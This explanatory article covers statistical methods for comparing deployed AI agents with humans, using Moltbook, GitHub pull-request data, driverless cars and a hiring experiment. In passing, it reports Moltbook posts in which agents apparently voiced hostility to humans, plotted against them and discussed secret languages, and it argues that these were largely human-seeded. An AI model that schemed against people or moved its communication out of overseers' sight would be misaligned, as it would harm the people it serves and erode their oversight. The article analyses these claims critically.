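# Comparing deployed AI agents with humans using observational data: methods and pitfalls

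## What is compared, and why a raw difference misleads

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as reading a forum, writing a reply, posting it and coming back later. People now run agents on public websites, in software projects and on city streets, where the agents leave records much as humans do. Researchers and journalists compare these records with human behavior, called the human baseline, to say how agents differ from people. In most of these places nobody assigned the work to agents or humans at random, so the comparison is a problem in observational statistics, which tries to learn about causes without a controlled experiment.

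On 6 February 2026, Fortune carried an Associated Press story with a headline about agents on a new forum who "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". The religion was Crustafarianism, which has five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt, as Huamani reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). This may not show that a large group of AI agents will develop a religion if left alone, because these agents may not have been left alone. Whether they were depends on how an agent gets onto the forum.

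### How an agent comes to post on Moltbook

Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities (submolts), comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on in the background of the operator's computer and can use the files and messaging apps there. An agent's operator is the person or firm that sets it up and can instruct it or act through its account. Operators direct their agents to join Moltbook, usually after giving them a few personality traits.

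*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent then joins and uses Moltbook. The agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, and the operator confirms by email and with a post on X. The agent also installs a text file, skill.md, which includes an instruction to add Moltbook to its recurring checklist. OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to run that checklist, so an agent that posts at three in the morning is there because its timer went off. At each visit, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows its steps, which are to check the feed and then optionally comment or post. A third file, rules.md, was added later and sets limits, such as how often an agent may post. These three files and the persona file that the operator writes are all instruction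 files, meaning text that an agent reads and follows.

Moltbook has changed a good deal since it made headlines. Meta bought it in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta seems to have wanted its registry, which ties agents to human owners, judging by an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. The forum is still running, but with far fewer active agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed it until 6 October 2026 and counted about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented. About 124,000 of them were active in the peak week around the launch. The number active each week then fell more than tenfold, and by October only a few tens of new agents appeared per day, though the forum still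 received roughly 10,000 posts daily. Much of the early research covers the first few days, so most of the agents it describes are no longer active.

### Rival explanations for the religion

At least five things could have produced Crustafarianism, or the appearance of it.

1. The model. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of human text, which includes both Reddit threads and science fiction about robots. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent sent to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes in it. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, adds that the models behind these agents have finished training and learn nothing lasting from what they do on the forum. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found many posts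 about identity and consciousness in the first days, and they mention both readings of such talk, emergent reflection and patterns from the training data.

2. The instructions. Moltbook's own files contain the advice that "communities need participation to thrive" and that an agent should "be the friend who shows up". An agent with a checklist that includes posting will post, whether or not it has anything to post about. Moltbook's managers also rewrote these files several times in the first weeks, and some of the agents' habits changed when they did.

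3. The operator. Somebody may have told an agent to found a religion, or given it a prophet's persona, or typed the posts personally. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one (the regular heartbeat gives researchers a partial test, since human meddling tends to disturb its rhythm). Kahn cites an investigation of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

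4. The platform. Moltbook ranks posts by votes and shows them to agents that then write replies. Once one agent has posted about robot consciousness, the post becomes part of the text that every replying agent works from, and more of the same follows. New members also all start in the same few default communities. A forum with this design might well throw up fads whoever the members were.

5. A few very active accounts. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analyzed the first three and a half days and measured how unevenly 6,159 agents shared the posting and commenting. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that all contribute equally and 1 means that a single agent writes everything, the figure was 0.839. About a third of all messages were exact duplicates. What looks like the culture of a population could be the output of a handful of its members.

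Registration counts can't be used to determine how many humans or AI agents were involved. Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents in early February, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli, a security researcher, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total still included those accounts, they made up well over half of it.

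These explanations can all be partly true, because posts on Moltbook result from the combination of a model, its instructions, the software around it, an operator and a platform. Suppose a researcher codes a sample of posts and finds religious talk in 5% of those on Moltbook and 1% of those on Reddit (the numbers are invented). Every explanation in the list predicts such a gap. The four-point difference is a fair description of the two websites, but a reader can't use it to decide which explanation to believe. Most people who quote such a gap want to make a claim about the first explanation.

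### Records, benchmarks and experiments

There are two established ways to test the agents properly, but both answer somewhat different questions from the ones the records raise.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. SWE-bench, for example, takes tasks from real issues in software projects and counts a task as resolved when the agent's code passes a set of hidden tests. Every agent gets the same tasks, so the comparison between agents is fair. But this kind of benchmark leaves out the people who would review the code and decide whether to accept it.

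A randomized experiment assigns real tasks to agents or humans by chance, so the two groups of tasks are alike on average in difficulty, urgency and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference in results that is too large to be explained by chance must then come from whether the tasks were assigned to agents or humans.

Observational data record what happened after people decided, for their own reasons, which jobs to give to agents and which to humans. The advantages are scale and realism, since the data can cover millions of actions that affect real users, reviewers and other drivers. The disadvantage is that the results reflect the reasons for those decisions as well as how well the agent or human did the job.

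Software development has the richest records of this sort. On GitHub, the largest site for shared code, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it or close it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a public dataset of more than 930,000 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from about 116,000 repositories (projects' code stores) and end on 1 August 2025, so they don't cover later agents. In one typical exchange, Copilot received an issue, wrote a patch and opened the pull request. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot revised the code and replied.

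*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that who sets an agent to work differs from product to product. Maintainers assign issues to Copilot. Devin receives tasks through Slack or a web page. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, often from the same editor or terminal in which they write their own code. The developer who starts a coding agent on a particular piece of work is its launcher. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, notes that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the launcher's account. For those three, the dataset's compilers had to identify the agent's work from traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line that credits Claude as co-author. If the trace is missing, the agent's work is labelled human, so Russo calls the human label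 an inference by exclusion.

Using an early version of the dataset, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones in popular repositories. They took this raw difference as a sign of quality gaps that benchmarks miss. It may be, but it may also reflect which jobs people gave to agents in the spring of 2025, how well they described those jobs, and how much they cared whether the result was merged.

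Driverless ride-hailing is the other main case. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs such a service in several American cities. The firm operates the cars with its own software and customers don't write personas for them, so it is much easier than on Moltbook to tell who acted. The records consist mainly of miles driven and crashes. Comparing them with human records is difficult because police reports and insurance claims miss many of the small bumps that a driverless car's sensors log.

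### Five ways for a comparison to go wrong

A confounder is something that affects both whether an agent or a human does a task and how the task turns out. Task difficulty is one example. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of documentation fixes and 50% of new features, no matter who wrote them. Agents open 80 documentation fixes and 20 features, while humans open 20 documentation fixes and 80 features.

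| | Documentation fixes merged | Features merged | Total merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Humans | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |

The agents are 24 points ahead overall, even though they do exactly as well as the humans on both kinds of task. With other numbers, the same arithmetic can hide a real difference.

Selection concerns which cases enter the record. Suppose a developer has an agent attempt ten changes, privately discards five bad ones, and opens pull requests for the other five, all of which maintainers merge. The public record then shows a 100% merge rate for an agent that failed half the time. Human programmers also discard drafts, so this distorts the comparison only to the extent that the two groups discard work at different rates, which public data do not reveal.

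Exposure means the amount of opportunity for an outcome to occur. Suppose a driverless fleet has 20 crashes in a year over 10 million miles, while the human drivers of the same city have 3,000 over a billion miles. The humans have 150 times as many crashes, but their crash rate is only 1.5 times as high, at 3 per million miles compared with the fleet's 2. Time can also be a form of exposure. The outcomes of the agent pull requests in Russo's study end on 30 July 2025, but Russo collected the human ones in June 2026, so a human pull request from the same day as an agent one had eleven more months to reach a decision. Russo dealt with this by cutting both groups off at the earlier date.

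Overlap means that both agents and humans appear in each kind of situation being compared. Of the 404 repositories in Russo's main sample, all with at least ten agent pull requests, 280 also had enough human ones to compare. The data from the other 124 can't show how human work would have fared there. The problem is far worse when comparing Moltbook with Reddit, which have no overlap because, officially, only agents participate on Moltbook and only humans on Reddit. Any difference between agents and humans is therefore also a difference between the two websites, and reweighting the posts cannot separate the two effects.

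Clustering occurs when observations come in groups whose members resemble each other. The most common message in Holtz's data appeared 2,623 times, word for word. Treating those copies as the views of 2,623 independent agents would give a very precise estimate, even though one person may have started them all. The same problem arises with coding agents. Li, Zhang and Hassan mention a developer who opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, compared with 176 without one in the previous three years. Those 164 all reflect one developer's habits, so they carry less information about coding agents in general than 164 pull requests from 164 different developers would. A margin of error that ignores this will be too narrow.

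## Stating which comparison is meant

Whether any of these problems matters depends on the question. If a maintainer only wants to compare how many agent and human pull requests the project merged last month, it makes no difference that the agents got easier jobs, but it matters a great deal if the maintainer is deciding whether to give agents more jobs. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate its estimand, and a full statement of it includes the population and the alternative. "Do agents behave differently from humans?" could refer to at least four estimands, and people who cite a gap between agents and humans often haven't picked one.

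The usual way to distinguish these comparisons is potential outcomes notation. For a task such as fixing a particular bug, Y is 1 if maintainers merge the fix and 0 if they don't. Y(agent) is the result if an agent does the task, and Y(human) is the result if a person does it. Only one of these happens for any given task, so nobody can observe the difference between them. A study can at best estimate the average difference over many tasks, written E[Y(agent) − Y(human)].

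### Four estimands

The descriptive gap, E[Y | agent] − E[Y | human], is the average outcome among the tasks that agents actually did minus the average among those that humans did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports one for the AIDev data. Maintainers had merged 76.80% of the closed agent pull requests and 82.82% of the closed human ones, a gap of about −6 percentage points. Estimating a descriptive gap requires complete records, correct labels for who acted and the same definition of the outcome for both groups, but it doesn't require a theory of why the outcomes differ. Comparisons of Moltbook with Reddit are also descriptive.

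A manager deciding whether to hand work to an agent needs the assignment effect, E[Y(agent) − Y(human)], which is how much the result changes on average when the same task goes to an agent instead of a person. Random assignment gives the cleanest data for estimating it; without random assignment, a researcher has to measure the confounders. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% got a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the switch to AI interviews very likely caused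 it.

Even in this experiment, some of the effect may come from how recruiters respond to an AI interview rather than from what the applicants said in it. Recruiters reviewed their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so they always knew who had asked the questions. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores on average, but relied less on those scores when they decided on offers.

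The label effect isolates that kind of response. It is the change in other people's behavior when they believe that an agent did the work and the work itself stays the same. The notation now needs two entries, first for who did the work and then for who the label names. For work that a human did, the label effect is E[Y(human, "agent") − Y(human, "human")]. The difference between openly agent-made and openly human-made work then splits into two parts:

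Y(agent, "agent") − Y(human, "human") = [Y(agent, "agent") − Y(human, "agent")] + [Y(human, "agent") − Y(human, "human")]

The gap in merge rates between agents and humans is the sum of the difference due to the work itself, with the label held fixed, and the effect of labelling the work as an agent's or a human's. When the label always matches the author, merge records show only the sum. People probably do treat the two kinds of work differently on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. Most of the agents' pull requests received no review, and the human ones were more likely to get direct feedback from a person.

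To measure a label effect, researchers show people identical work under different labels. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomized whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or senior engineer. The AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 on a standardized scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06), while a senior label raised them by 0.18. Earlier experiments had found a penalty for AI use, including one by Gai and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues discuss. In that experiment, reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%)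 used AI to write code. The label effect seems to depend on who reads the label, so an estimate from one workplace may not hold in another. The Microsoft label also described a human author who had used AI as a tool, rather than an agent as the author, and some participants may have overlooked it.

The seniority labels in this experiment help explain a gap in real records. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had earlier examined more than two million code reviews at Google and found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing heavy pushback than junior ones. The records couldn't show whether seniors wrote better code or reviewers went easier on them. Butler and colleagues roughly estimate that bias in reviewing identical code could account for about a third of the difference. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for agents and humans, but this one is a good model for it.

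The admission effect is the effect on a whole community or project of letting agents take part. It equals E[C(open) − C(closed)], where C is some outcome for the community, such as how long its human contributors wait for a review, and "open" and "closed" refer to whether agents are admitted. Agents also affect other people's work, so the admission effect isn't the sum of the assignment effects on single tasks. For example, reviewers with many agent pull requests to read have less time for human ones. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) deals with a related problem, in which a platform tests a change on a mixed population of people and AI accounts. It lets each member's outcome depend on what happens to every other member, then averages the effect over the humans only. The same notation would suit the admission of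 agents.

Estimating an admission effect requires comparing communities that admitted agents with similar ones that didn't, or the same communities before and after, as in studies of projects that adopt a coding agent. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that AIDev leaves out repositories that prohibit AI-generated pull requests, so AIDev alone can't be used to compare projects that admit agents with those that don't. Moltbook is also unsuitable, because it officially has no human members who could be affected.

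All four estimands apply to driverless cars. The descriptive gap is the difference between the fleet's crash rate and that of human drivers. The assignment effect is what would change if human drivers made the fleet's trips. A label effect could arise if other drivers behave differently near a car they can see is driverless. The admission effect is the change in the city's total crashes after the service arrives. Because that total includes crashes on trips people would otherwise have made by train or not at all, a fleet could have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still add to it.

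### Whether being an AI can be a cause

Three of these estimands are causal, and there is a well-known objection to applying causal language to something like being an AI. The statistician Paul Holland stated it in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation", and *Labour by Design* (2022) traces the idea to Donald Rubin in 1975. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that, on this view, a causal effect is well defined only for something that could, at least in principle, be manipulated. A teacher can choose whether to coach a student, so coaching can have an effect on her exam results. Race and sex are the standard hard cases, because nobody can assign them to a person.

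Being an AI seems to be another hard case. Nobody can turn Copilot into a human to see how its pull requests would fare, and even if someone could, the result would no longer be Copilot. On Holland's view, an AI has no potential outcome as a human, so "the effect of being an AI" is undefined.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), rejects this restriction and thinks researchers need not distinguish between variables that can be manipulated and variables that can't. But a study of agents can mostly avoid the dispute by choosing a different unit. For an assignment effect, the unit is the task, and a manager can give the same bug report to Copilot or to a colleague. For an admission effect, the unit is the community, which its moderators can open or close. For label effects, a study can use a solution from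 research on discrimination. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 to study the effect of perceived race or sex, and in an experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on otherwise identical résumés. Researchers can change a line of text about AI use just as easily.

Critics of the résumé approach think it leaves out what people care about. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes Sen and Wasow's view that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of many attributes that researchers can study one at a time. The drawback is that researchers then set aside the effect of the category as a whole. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) adds Kohler-Hausmann's worry that changing one stick might change how the others make up the category.

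An agent is also a bundle, made up of a model, instructions, software, an operator and a platform. The objection has less force here because a manager can assign a task to the whole bundle. But the resulting estimate applies to that bundle, such as Copilot in June 2025 with one project's instruction file, not to AI in general. Whether to count the instructions as part of the agent is a separate choice.

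The reply works less well for Moltbook. An agent there wakes on its heartbeat, looks at the feed and decides whether to post, so it has no assigned task that somebody could have given to a person instead. A researcher could create one, for example by randomly assigning threads to agents and paid humans and asking them to reply if they feel like it. That would be a sound experiment on commissioned replies, but it would not settle whether agents are more religious than people when left alone, and it's hard to think of an assignment that would.

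### Writing the protocol of the missing experiment

A good way to check whether a causal question makes sense is to write down the experiment that would answer it. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, turned this into a procedure for medical research. The researcher specifies the randomized trial that would settle the question, called the target trial, then uses existing records to imitate it as closely as possible. They list seven components that the trial's protocol should cover. For coding agents, the protocol might read as follows.

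| Component | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Bug reports in projects that accept agents' work, at the moment a maintainer marks them as ready to fix |
| Strategies | Give the bug to Copilot, in a stated version and with the project's usual instruction file, or to a regular contributor who works without an agent; reviewers may help either as they normally would |
| Assignment | A coin flip for each bug, with the result known to everyone |
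| Follow-up | From the coin flip until 90 days later |
| Outcome | Whether the project has merged a fix for the bug |
| Causal contrast | The difference between the two assigned groups, whether or not the assigned party finished the job |
| Analysis | Compare the shares of bugs fixed, with a margin of error that allows for resemblance between bugs from the same project |

Copilot suits this exercise because maintainers assign issues to it, and the comparison can begin at that visible moment, which Hernán and Robins call time zero. Researchers must settle eligibility by then and count outcomes only from then on. A dataset of pull requests starts later, so it misses the attempts that agents and humans abandoned before opening one. A researcher who wants to imitate the trial should therefore collect bug reports and follow each one forward.

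The choice of time zero can reverse a result. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe a famous example in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. An observational study found a lower risk of heart disease among women already using hormone therapy than among women who weren't, but a later randomized trial found a higher risk with the therapy. Women who had fallen ill soon after starting were less likely to still be among the users in the observational study. When researchers reanalyzed the same observational data, comparing women who were just starting therapy with women who weren't, they also found a higher risk. A survey of developers who still use a coding agent after a year would have the same bias, because most of those who had bad results in the first month would have stopped using it.

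For the same reason, a study can't choose its cases by what happened to them afterwards. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept only closed pull requests from projects with permissive licenses that had received at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. This reduced 33,596 pull requests to 7,156. They wanted to be sure that somebody had evaluated the work, and they were comparing agents with one another. The filter would distort a comparison with humans more, because most agent pull requests get no review, so it would discard most of the agents' work and a smaller share of the humans'. A randomized trial also couldn't apply the filter when assigning tasks, because the reviews and comments come later.

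Writing out the strategies means deciding how to treat help from reviewers. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 28 of them, reviewers gave feedback and the agent revised its code, and in another 28, reviewers added code of their own. Under the protocol above, all of these count as successes for Copilot, because the strategy is to give it the bug and help as usual. Medical researchers call the effect of assigning a strategy an intention-to-treat effect. Measuring how well Copilot works alone means estimating a per-protocol effect, the effect of following a strategy throughout. This is harder to estimate because reviewers presumably step in more often when the code needs it.

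The choice of outcome deserves as much thought. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons like duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% gave no visible reason. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter also did the merging in 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of human ones, so a merge is often just approval by the person who launched the agent. A researcher interested in code quality might do better to count the fixes that survive for six months.

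Random assignment is the one component of a target trial that records can't supply. Researchers instead adjust for whatever influenced the choice between agent and human, but as Hansford and colleagues stress, specifying a target trial doesn't ensure that the records contain the information needed to do this. It does prevent errors of timing and selection, which are common. They cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than three quarters had at least one avoidable bias from a badly chosen time zero.

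### Selection by delegation

On GitHub, people rather than a coin flip decide which tasks to delegate, usually for reasons related to how the job will turn out. This selection by delegation made agents look better than equally good humans in the earlier example of documentation fixes and features, and it can even make the worse worker look better. In the invented example below, humans do better than agents on both easy and hard changes.

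| | Easy changes merged | Hard changes merged | Easy changes as share of all | Total merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 90% | 40% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Humans | 92% | 50% | 30% | 62.6% |

The agents' overall average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, and the humans' is 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 50 = 62.6. The descriptive gap is 17.4 points in the agents' favor, although the agents are 2 points behind on easy changes and 10 points behind on hard ones.

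Standardization removes the effect of differences in task mix by recomputing both averages as if agents and humans had done the same mix of tasks. The size of the gap depends on whose mix is used. With the agents' mix, humans would have had 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 50 = 83.6% of their changes merged, so the agents are 3.6 percentage points behind. With the humans' mix, agents would have had 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55% merged, so they are 7.6 points behind.

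Both answers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. The −3.6 is the average effect on the tasks that people now delegate, E[Y(agent) − Y(human) | agent]. A project deciding whether to take those tasks back should use this figure, since it would gain 3.6 merges per hundred tasks by doing so. The −7.6 is the average effect on the tasks that people now keep, E[Y(agent) − Y(human) | human], so the project would lose 7.6 merges per hundred of those tasks by handing them over as well. The two figures differ because the agents' disadvantage is larger on hard changes, and people keep most of the hard ones. If the disadvantage were the same on easy and hard changes, any mix would give the same answer. The average effect across all tasks is between the two figures, at −5.6 if agents and humans do equally many.

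The same numbers give the part of the descriptive gap that comes from delegation. Humans would have had 83.6% of their changes merged on the agents' tasks but had only 62.6% merged on their own, so the agents' tasks were 21 points easier for a human. Adding the −3.6-point effect of using agents on those tasks gives the 17.4-point gap. This breakdown is right only if "easy" means the same thing in both groups. If developers give agents the easiest of the easy changes, standardizing by two categories leaves some of the selection in place, and the agents' true disadvantage is larger than 3.6 points.

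In real data, the mix of tasks can also put agents at a disadvantage. Pinna and colleagues found that acceptance of agents' pull requests ranged from 84.0% for chores (routine upkeep) and 82.1% for documentation to 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. This may partly be because reviewers are less strict about documentation. According to Pham and Ghaleb, new features made up 42.79% of the agents' work but only 28.48% of the humans', while chores were the humans' third most common type and were not among the agents' four most common. By type alone, agents seem to have had the harder tasks, so some of their 6-point deficit could be due to which tasks people delegated to them. Type is a crude guide to difficulty, though, since a new feature can be one button or a whole payment system.

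In the hiring experiment, one group of applicants could choose their interviewer, so this kind of selection can be observed directly. Of those who chose, 78% took the AI. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human, and did slightly worse on the analytical test. If the firm had let everyone choose, the AI would have interviewed somewhat weaker applicants, and Jabarian and Henkel might have underestimated it when comparing the results. They could see this difference because the firm tested every applicant who got that far. Researchers who match agent and human pull requests on GitHub can only use what the project recorded, which usually doesn't include a developer's hunch that a bug will be hard to fix.

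## Establishing who acted: operators behind agents and agents among humans

Neither the "agent" label nor the "human" label reliably shows who acted on Moltbook or GitHub, although the calculations so far assume that both do.

People produce some of the "agent" records. An agent posts on the forum Moltbook by sending the server a request with its API key, a password for programs, and a person with the key can do the same. Operators can use their own agents' keys. In the first days, an unsecured database exposed everyone else's keys as well, so a person who found it could post as any agent on the site (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, describes the forum as it was intended to work, with humans able to post only through AI assistants.

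AI also produces some of the "human" records, because researchers who study GitHub count an agent's work as human when it leaves no trace.

An operator may type a post personally, tell the agent to write one, or only write the agent's persona. Which of these posts are mislabelled as the agent's depends on the estimand. If "agent" means the whole system, including the operator, only the typed post is mislabelled. If the question is what models do when nobody prompts them, the post the agent was told to write is mislabelled too.

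Some studies of Moltbook don't check whether the accounts are non-human. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges this and limits its findings to text that looks agent-like under its coding scheme. Ownership records are of limited help. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents to a single X account, while the next largest owner has 4. The account belongs to Moltbook's creator, who made many of these agents to maintain and test the site, so those agents were not ordinary members.

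### How much a wrong label matters

Suppose a share a of the agent sample is really human, and a share b of the human sample is really agents. Write A for the average outcome among true agents and H for the average among true humans. If the misfiled cases behave like the rest of their true group, the averages that a researcher sees are:

agent sample: (1 − a)A + aH

human sample: (1 − b)H + bA

Subtracting one from the other gives:

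observed gap = (1 − a − b)(A − H)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the observed gap is only 60% of the true gap. In the invented example from earlier, religious talk appears in 5% of posts on Moltbook and 1% of posts on Reddit. At these error rates, the true figures would be 7% for agents and about 0.3% for humans, a gap of 6.7 points rather than the observed 4.

Errors of this kind make the two groups look more alike than they are. If a and b add up to 1, the observed gap is zero, and if they add up to more than 1, it changes sign. A researcher who knows both shares can correct the observed gap by dividing it by (1 − a − b), which also widens the margin of error by the same factor. Researchers usually don't know the shares very well. If b is 0.1 and a could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the observed 4-point gap corresponds to a true gap of between 5 and 10 points.

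A researcher can assume that the true difference between agents and humans is at least as large as the measured one only if mislabeled accounts behave like the rest of their true group, and on Moltbook they probably don't. Someone posing as an agent is unlikely to write what they would write on Reddit, and may want to write something that gets into the news. Suppose real agents mention religion in 2% of their posts, people posing as agents do so in 12%, and these people write 30% of the sample. The Moltbook average is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5%. If the Reddit average is 1%, with no hidden agents, the observed gap is 4 points. Correcting for mislabeling by dividing by 0.7 would raise it to 5.7 points. But the true gap is only 1 point, and the other 3 observed points come from people posing as agents.

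The general formula also needs H′, the average among humans in the agent sample, and A′, the average among agents in the human sample.

observed gap = (1 − a)A + aH′ − (1 − b)H − bA′

On GitHub, the main concern is agent work that is counted as human because developers removed the agent's traces. These developers might also be the ones who rewrite most of the agent's code before submitting it. Suppose maintainers merge 70% of visible agent work, 80% of human work and 90% of this polished hidden work, which makes up a fifth of the sample labelled human. That sample's average merge rate rises to 82%, so the mislabelling widens the measured gap between agents and humans from 10 points to 12.

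### Li's timing test

Li used the timing of posts to try to identify which Moltbook accounts had people prompting them. An agent driven only by its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time.

The measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a standard deviation of about 5.2 hours, so it scores 1.3. Li used only posts, since a mention can prompt an agent to comment at an irregular time, and dropped gaps of under a second as duplicate submissions. An account needed at least five posts, which give four gaps.

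The data run from the launch to 10 February 2026 and contain 226,938 posts. Of the 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had enough posts to get a score. Li classifies the 15.3% of these that scored under 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored over 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% scored in between and could be either.

Li's main check on the method uses an unplanned outage. After the security firm Wiz discovered the exposed database, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's credentials, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts directed by people came back first, and that the timing scores are therefore evidence of human involvement.

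Li then traced six themes that had attracted attention. For each theme, Li searched for keywords such as "church of molt", found the earliest message that contained one, looked up its author's timing score, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart. Li counts a theme as human-seeded if its first author scored over 1.0 or if the theme became less than half as common after the restart. Li reasons that content that depends on people should fade when people have to reconnect their agents. Li makes an exception for themes suggested in Moltbook's own files.

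| Theme | First author's score | Decline after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Over 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Over 1.0 | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Over 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | None | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | None | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

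None of the six began with an account that Li classifies as autonomous. Li concludes that the religion, the talk of consciousness and the manifestos were "likely human performances staged through AI intermediaries". That conclusion, if correct, would settle much of the argument about Moltbook's first week.

### Whether irregular means human

Li recognizes that an account could post irregularly for reasons other than human involvement, such as an unreliable computer or a persona that is only sometimes interested. So Li looked for other signs of human involvement that should accompany irregular timing, such as promotional posts or owners with throwaway X accounts, but found almost no association. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and neither result was statistically significant. Li takes this to mean that timing,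 content and ownership capture separate dimensions of human influence, but the same result would also appear if timing had little to do with human influence.

Five days earlier, the first version of the paper had reported the opposite. Li wrote in the abstract that timing "converges with independent content, ownership, and network indicators". Even then, the association with ownership was weak (Cramér's V of 0.11), with throwaway owners behind 18.3% of the most regular accounts and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. For the second version, Li extended the data from ten days to fourteen, left comments out of the timing calculation, raised the minimum from three posts to five and scored content by simple pattern matching. The associations disappeared, the autonomous share fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and the human-influenced share rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. The two versions would therefore give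 very different values of a for the dilution formula.

The shutdown doesn't validate the timing test, because Li gives two incompatible accounts of it. In the abstract and discussion, Li says that human-influenced accounts returned first. In the results, however, Li reports that the autonomous share jumped from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed posting before human operators did. Li treats both accounts as support for the timing scores, but if either order of return would have counted as confirmation, the shutdown was a weak test. The 36.9% that Li uses for comparison is probably left over from the first version of the paper, since the second version's overall figure is 54.8%.

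A more basic problem is that an agent can post irregularly without human intervention. Li doesn't make the following calculations, which require only the definition of the score.

Suppose an agent runs at fixed intervals, called heartbeats, and posts with probability p each time. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p, so its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), whatever the length of the interval. This falls below 0.5, as Li's autonomous category requires, only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. Moltbook's checklist makes posting optional, so an agent that follows it and posts selectively will usually fall outside that category.

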